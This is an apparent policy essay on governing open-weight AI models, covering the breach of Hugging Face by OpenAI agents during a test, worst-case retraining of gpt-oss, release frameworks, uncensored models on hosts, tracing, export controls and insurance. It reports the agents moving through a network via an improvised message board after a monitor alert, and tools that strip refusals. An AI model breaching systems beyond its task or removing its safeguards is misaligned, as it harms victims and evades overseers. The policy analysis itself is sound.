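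Hugging Face advises other organisations to prepare for attacks by having a capable model they can run themselves. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. The problem may also be fixable without open weights, since OpenAI had already begun offering verified security staff access to its models for risky work. But in this case the open model was the one that helped, and a company under attack can't wait for somebody to approve its application.

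The attackers were two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). OpenAI had every governance capacity that the dental practice lacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test didn't need to stop.

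Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). That is fair, but secrecy wasn't the only problem. OpenAI's own staff had seen the warning, and publishing the weights would not have made them stop the test.

Closed models did make it easier to find the responsible party. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own. A criminal running a downloaded model would have had no reason to come forward. Outsiders can examine an open model's weights, but they often can't find the person who used them. The accountability gap is smaller with a closed model because one company usually has the means to prevent harm and is easy to identify. However, outsiders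 depend on that company to find out what went wrong. The public learned about the June warning only because OpenAI disclosed it.

### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could measure how much a new model helps criminals who already have the previous one, or whether volunteers publish less after a change in the law. They could also test whether restrictions just move people to foreign models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, predicts that they would, because most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. If so, an American ban would mostly hurt American developers. The case for a ban is stronger if companies and criminals would struggle to replace the banned models.

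Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepts that a model will bring $2 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the benefit, and some people would release the model on that basis. Others would refuse to expose strangers to such a disaster, especially if the benefits go to different people and nobody can take the model back.

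People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Buytaert wants clear evidence of catastrophic danger before a government blocks a release, because restrictions can entrench a few large companies. Someone more worried about irreversible mistakes would require the developer to show that the model is safe enough before releasing it. Evidence about a new model is usually poor, so the choice of who bears the burden largely determines whether the model is released.

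The dental patient's case raises a simpler question of fairness. If the developer, the volunteers and the software company had all taken reasonable care and the assistant had still recommended a double dose, the patient would have to pay the hospital bill under a fault-based rule. Supporters of strict liability think the people who gain from a technology should pay for the injuries it causes. Opponents think it is unfair to charge someone who did nothing wrong. The two sides cannot settle this disagreement by measuring the model's error rate.

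## What could narrow the gap?

Some proposed measures for open-weight models would reduce harm, while others would help establish who is responsible for it. A filter that blocked questions about doses would have protected the dental patient, but nobody would have been accountable if it failed. The patient's lawyers would have benefited from a record of who uploaded each version of the model, though this would not have made the assistant safer. The measures also differ in when they take effect and who bears the expense.

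| When | Measure | Who acts or pays | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Worst-case testing | Developer | Safety, and accountability if the developer publishes the results |
| Before release | Release thresholds and staged release | Developer, or a regulator if the law requires them | Safety |
| After release | Removing models from hosts | Host | Safety, a little |
| After release | Tracing derivatives | Developer and host | Accountability |
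| After release | Incident reporting | Deployers, hospitals and regulators | Both |
| Before or after release | Export controls and bans | Governments, and users who lose access | Safety, where they work |
| During use | Shared tests and public testing institutes | Governments, developers and trade bodies | Both |
| During use | Ready-made filters | Developers and deployers | Safety |
| During use | Help for poorer countries | Donors and richer governments | Safety |
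| During use | Insurance | Deployers, through premiums | Both |

### Testing the worst version

In a worst-case test, the developer removes the model's refusals, trains it further on dangerous tasks and measures what the result can do before deciding whether to publish the weights.

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss in 2025 and reported it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training systems and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused requests, and others with extra training in biology or hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three Chinese open-weight models.

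After retraining, gpt-oss almost never refused and kept its general ability. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it answered questions it had refused before. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, but often only slightly. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

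Extra training in hacking achieved very little. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly or abandoned a working approach too early, problems that have little to do with security.

OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little risk and published them in August 2025. That conclusion does not apply to later models such as GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks, but another developer could use the same method to assess its own models.

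Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and fairly simple tools for the test, so a better attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable. But they didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, which exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could do. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Anyone with the money can now repeat the test, but it is too late to influence the release.

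The result also depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving this vague, and proposes that before testing they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their plans before a trial. Without such a plan, a developer that dislikes a result can decide afterwards that no real attacker would have made that much effort.

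The amount of testing has to depend on what a model might do, because a million-dollar test would make no sense for a student's small model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches designed for open-weight models and found that, of 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four and most met none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes worst-case testing as necessary but uncommon, and as something nobody yet knows how to do rigorously.

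The main weakness of worst-case testing is that few developers do it. Even when they do, a good result gives only limited reassurance, because a later attacker may find something the testers missed. A bad result is more informative, and if the developer publishes it or a court obtains it, nobody can later claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Deciding what to release

A test protects people only if some result would stop the release. Zhang notes that governments recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards available but have no clear rule for when to use it.

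Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, and Z.ai offered a set of rules in November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They ask developers to judge a model on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and who will be watching.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model.
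- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do once a well-funded team has retrained it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The developer then places it in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to do harm | Publish the weights |
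| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra protection from the developer and hosts | Release in stages, or only to vetted people |
| Red | The model has crossed a set limit for a danger such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release |

Concordia AI and Z.ai want open models to meet a stricter threshold than closed ones. A closed model with dangerous capabilities can be acceptable to release if account checks, filters and monitoring stop most people from using those capabilities. Anyone can download an open model, and one skilled team can strip its safeguards and share the result with people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

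They give no formula, but a simple one shows how large the difference might be. Let D be the total yearly damage that society is prepared to tolerate, N the number of people who want to misuse the model, and s the share of them whom the developer's controls stop. The most damage that each remaining attacker can be allowed to do is:

Tolerable damage per attacker = D / (N × (1 − s))

Suppose D is $10 million, N is 1,000 and a closed service stops 95% of attackers. Each of the other 50 could do $200,000 of damage before the total became intolerable. With open weights, s is close to zero, so nearly all 1,000 attackers get through and the limit falls to about $10,000 each. On these invented figures, an open model would have to be a twentieth as useful to an attacker as a closed one. The true ratio could be smaller, because an open model also helps defenders, which the framework counts as part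 of societal resilience.

Under that dimension of the framework, the same model can be acceptable in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one. But a developer can't publish weights for Japan alone, so it presumably has to consider the least prepared country that criminals might attack, which the framework does not require.

Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend lighter checks for releases well below the frontier set by the best closed models. This reduces the burden on small developers, but the frontier keeps advancing. A model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 might count as well below it in two years, when many hospitals will still be running today's software. Under the framework, developers would review their thresholds as capabilities build up over successive releases, which partly addresses this problem.

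Three of the framework's eight contributors came from Z.ai, so a developer helped write the standard for its own products. Z.ai knows what is practical, and companies are more likely to follow rules that one of them helped write. But the framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and states that the weights were released only after safety evaluations were complete. The published model then refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. The framework doesn't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone. The model seems unlikely to be green, since a green model must be acceptably safe even without its safeguards. If it was yellow, two weeks of access for selected partners would have had to remove most of the danger.

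Nobody can penalise Z.ai for departing from the framework either, but journalists and customers can compare the company's conduct with its own written standard, which makes it a little more accountable than before.

In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that public AI safety institutes, rather than companies, should take the lead in setting thresholds and test methods. They were worried about inconsistency between companies. In 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on a closed model because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published an open one that scored higher on general tests. Those scores don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it shows why thresholds that each company sets for itself offer limited protection.

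Özcan and colleagues propose keeping most models open. If a model was too dangerous to publish but valuable to science, researchers would need approval to download it, much as they do to use patient records from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that developers would have to pay to build and run these systems, and that some models might never become safe enough to publish.

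Approved researchers can leak files, however. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users depend on whoever runs it, as they would with a closed service.

Staged release at least gives defenders time. AISI recommends that they use their access to the best closed models now, before the same hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, a company that installs security fixes within days can benefit a great deal from that time, but a hospital that replaces its software every ten years can't.

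### What hosts can remove

Once the weights are public, a large host controls more copies than anyone else. Hugging Face stores more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Hugging Face's content policy forbids models made or shared to damage systems, break into them or write malicious code.

In July 2026 the site nevertheless hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in Transformer. These tags mean that someone has removed the model's refusals. This doesn't necessarily break the policy, which is about purpose. A novelist might want such a model, and so might a security researcher whose ordinary model refuses to discuss an attack.

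Experts disagree about whether hosts should keep these models, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that removes refusals from models, claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert, agrees that defenders can use these models but also sees a clear risk in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor who works on technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk.

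Hugging Face does remove some models. In early October, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. 何 reports that Hugging Face left up other models from the same account, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. If it removed the first model because of the advertising, the uploader could avoid another removal by leaving hacking out of the description.

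A host could test the models instead of relying on their labels. Casper and colleagues warn that this is difficult at such a scale, especially if the tests involve retraining each model. Even an accurate test could also flag many models wrongly. Suppose 6,500 of 3 million models break a rule, and a test catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 6,175 models that break the rule and 29,935 that don't, so staff would have to review about 36,000 models by hand to avoid punishing people whose models follow the rule.

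Removing a model still helps, but mostly against people who don't search very hard, because other copies survive. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the first site has nothing suitable, but a ransomware gang will keep looking.

Concordia AI and Z.ai regard hosts and deployers as the main remaining control after release, and suggest that hosts check who their users are. These checks would let the dental patient's lawyers find the first volunteer, but would also drive away some harmless volunteers who don't want to give a website their identity documents.

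A new owner may soon make these decisions. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and the deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia can easily afford more reviewers, and a court or regulator would be dealing with one of the richest companies in the world. But Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it profits when people download more models. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would support models "from every model builder" and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. Those promises protect Nvidia's competitors but don't cover how the site will treat models without safeguards.

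### Tracing models and reporting incidents

Tracing relies on the model itself rather than on licence terms and warnings, which depend on what people write and tend to disappear within a few rounds of modification. One method compares the weights of two models, since a fine-tuned version usually stays numerically close to its parent. Another hides a signal in the original, such as an odd reply to a secret prompt, and checks whether a suspected derivative gives the same reply. Developers can also try to make a model leave a statistical pattern, known as a watermark, in everything it writes.

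People can defeat all of these methods, and text watermarks are particularly fragile because anyone with the weights can retrain the model or change how it picks words. Concordia AI and Z.ai still see some value in tracing because it makes anonymous misuse harder.

Tracing would probably work better on careless people than on criminals. Neither volunteer in the dental example was hiding anything, so an expert could have shown which model the assistant came from. If the developer had discovered a fault in that model, the host could have warned the makers of models derived from it. But the expert needs the model file, and the patient has only a screenshot. Tracing also doesn't establish blame, since the original model may have answered the same question safely.

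Incident reporting would cover cases where somebody notices the harm but can't investigate it. Doctors and patients already report suspected side effects of medicines to national regulators, who look for patterns that no single doctor could see. Reports to a similar system for AI would need to include the question, the reply, the injury and the exact version of the model. The software company could easily record the version by saving a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Two hospitals with matching checksums would know they were using the same model.

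Developers can help too, even though they can't see how downloaded copies are used. Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest watching for abuse on similar models that run as services. If criminals start asking a company's hosted model for help attacking hospital software, others are probably asking private copies for the same help.

Reporting AI incidents serves both safety and accountability, but the two can conflict. A software company is more likely to report its own mistake if the report stays confidential and nobody can use it in court. Other companies then learn of the problem sooner, but a patient harmed by the mistake loses evidence. A reasonable compromise would keep reports confidential but require the company to hand over its original logs in a lawsuit. The bigger difficulty is that a receptionist who hears about a wrong dose may not recognise it as an AI incident.

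### Export controls and bans

Governments can also try to stop models from crossing borders. In January 2025 the US government introduced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as described in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The rule did not apply to published weights, so every openly released model was automatically exempt, as *The open weight paradox* points out. On that wording, a company would have needed a licence to send a model above that threshold to one foreign partner, but not to publish its weights for anyone to download. The Trump administration dropped the rule a few months later.

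In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its best models. According to Lawfare, this was the first US export control on a model instead of on chips. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards.

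Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, takes the reversal as evidence that such controls are hard to sustain while people can get similar abilities elsewhere. AISI found GLM-5.2 well behind the best closed models at hacking, so it was not a full substitute, but no government order could turn it off.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. The obvious points come before publication, when a government can stop a developer from publishing a model or restrict the chips that a foreign developer needs to train its next one. Neither measure affects copies that people have already downloaded.

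In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering a different kind of ban, which would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Law-abiding businesses such as the dental software company would have had to switch models, but that company might well have made the same mistake with the new one. Criminals would have ignored the ban, and it would not have applied to foreign users. It would also have hindered defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate the attack on its own systems.

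Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, opposes banning open-weight models. He worries most that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, which they could do without publishing anything. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts that this means Anthropic supports open models, and accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes them good.

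A US law against publishing dangerous weights might also violate the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system whether or not they do. When American governments license speech in advance, courts normally require quick decisions and a prompt hearing before a judge. Quick decisions would be hard if licensing depended on a worst-case test that takes months.

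China's government could restrict more of the strongest open-weight models than any other government, but it hasn't decided whether to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Even if China stopped new releases, the models its companies had already published would remain in circulation.

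Hedlin wants the US to compete with Chinese models rather than ban them, by making the development of safer open-weight models a national priority. This might help the many users who just want a free model that works, but someone choosing a model for an attack has no reason to pick the safer one.

### Making users better equipped

None of the measures so far would have led the dental software company to check doses. Sharing tests is probably the cheapest way to do that. In the earlier invented example, a thousand companies saved almost $40 million by using the same test design. A dental association or a medicines regulator could commission a set of questions about common drugs, with answers from pharmacists, and let any company use it. The association would pay for the test once, and its members would pay only to run it on their own versions.

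Whoever maintains the test would need to keep some questions private and replace others regularly, so that developers don't train models on them. Companies would also have less excuse for skipping a cheap, well-known test, and a court might well consider a company careless for ignoring it. Shared tests could therefore improve accountability as well as safety.

Shared tools can check files too. Özcan and colleagues describe Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI that looks for hidden backdoors and other weaknesses. It has found problems in thousands of models on Hugging Face. Özcan and colleagues worry that hospitals and other public services may be unable to afford such tools, which is a good argument for subsidising them.

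Ready-made filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, give small deployers some of the protection a closed service provides. A determined criminal can remove them, but they can prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse. Concordia AI and Z.ai also see them as a starting point for deployers who want to build something better.

Most such filters look for requests about weapons, crime or sex, so they would have let the dental patient's question through. The software company would have needed its own filter. A simple rule blocking every reply that contained both a medicine's name and a number would have been crude and annoying, but it would have kept the patient out of hospital.

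Public testing institutes could help more deployers if they covered more subjects. Özcan and colleagues found that Britain's institute focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular uses of AI. They recommend bringing in specialists from other fields, citing the international chemical weapons watchdog, which has a board of scientists to advise it on new developments. A health ministry could similarly lend pharmacists to an AI institute for a few months. To make companies act on their findings, institutes also need power or the support of a regulator that has it. CAISI could describe the weaknesses of GLM-5.3 but had no power to make Z.ai respond.

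Poorer countries need this help soon because public authorities outside the richest countries are already modifying models. Lawfare reports that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, in June 2026. Brazil is a middle-income country with strong universities, and many governments have far fewer resources.

Neighbouring countries could share the cost of designing tests. Swahili is widely spoken in Kenya, Tanzania and several other countries, so one test of medical advice in Swahili could serve all their health ministries. If designing it cost $40,000 and running it on one model cost $5,000, as in the earlier example, four ministries that split the design cost could each test their own model for $15,000. Foreign donors could easily pay for that. They would find it harder to keep trained testers in government jobs when private companies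 pay several times as much, and the test is of little use if nobody can rerun it after the next update.

### Insurance

Insurance would help the dental patient most directly, because an insurer can pay even if the software company can't. It can also make the company more careful, because an insurer that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. American insurers, for example, have inspected steam boilers since the 1860s to prevent explosions.

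In the earlier example, a $45,000 test cut the yearly chance of a $300,000 overdose from 20% to 2%, but a software company with only $100,000 in assets had no financial reason to run it. Suppose the law required the company to carry full insurance. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the premium would be:

| | Test | Premium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company does not test | $0 | 20% × $300,000 = $60,000 | $60,000 |
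| Company tests | $45,000 | 2% × $300,000 = $6,000 | $51,000 |

The company now saves $9,000 by testing, even if it has few assets. If it has 500 dental practices as customers, the total comes to about $100 a year per practice. The law could exempt hobbyists who give models away, since the insurance requirement would apply to businesses that sell a product. Even without a law, a large customer could require insurance in its contract.

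Insurance only rewards testing if the insurer can tell a good test from a bad one. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but so few injuries have been traced to open-weight models that they have almost no data to use. They may charge far too much, or exclude AI from their policies. A new insurer might also charge everyone the same, which would remove the reward for testing.

Products built on open weights are also difficult to insure because thousands of them can share a single flaw. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so premiums from the other houses cover the loss. If a popular compressed model turned out to give bad medical advice, hundreds of insured companies could make claims in the same month.

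Insurance is least suited to disasters. No ordinary policy would cover the losses if a country's hospitals shut down. American nuclear operators, who face a similar problem, buy as much insurance as the market offers and must pay into a shared fund after a serious accident. The law caps their total liability. AI developers could set up something similar, but it would be hard to make Chinese developers contribute under American law.
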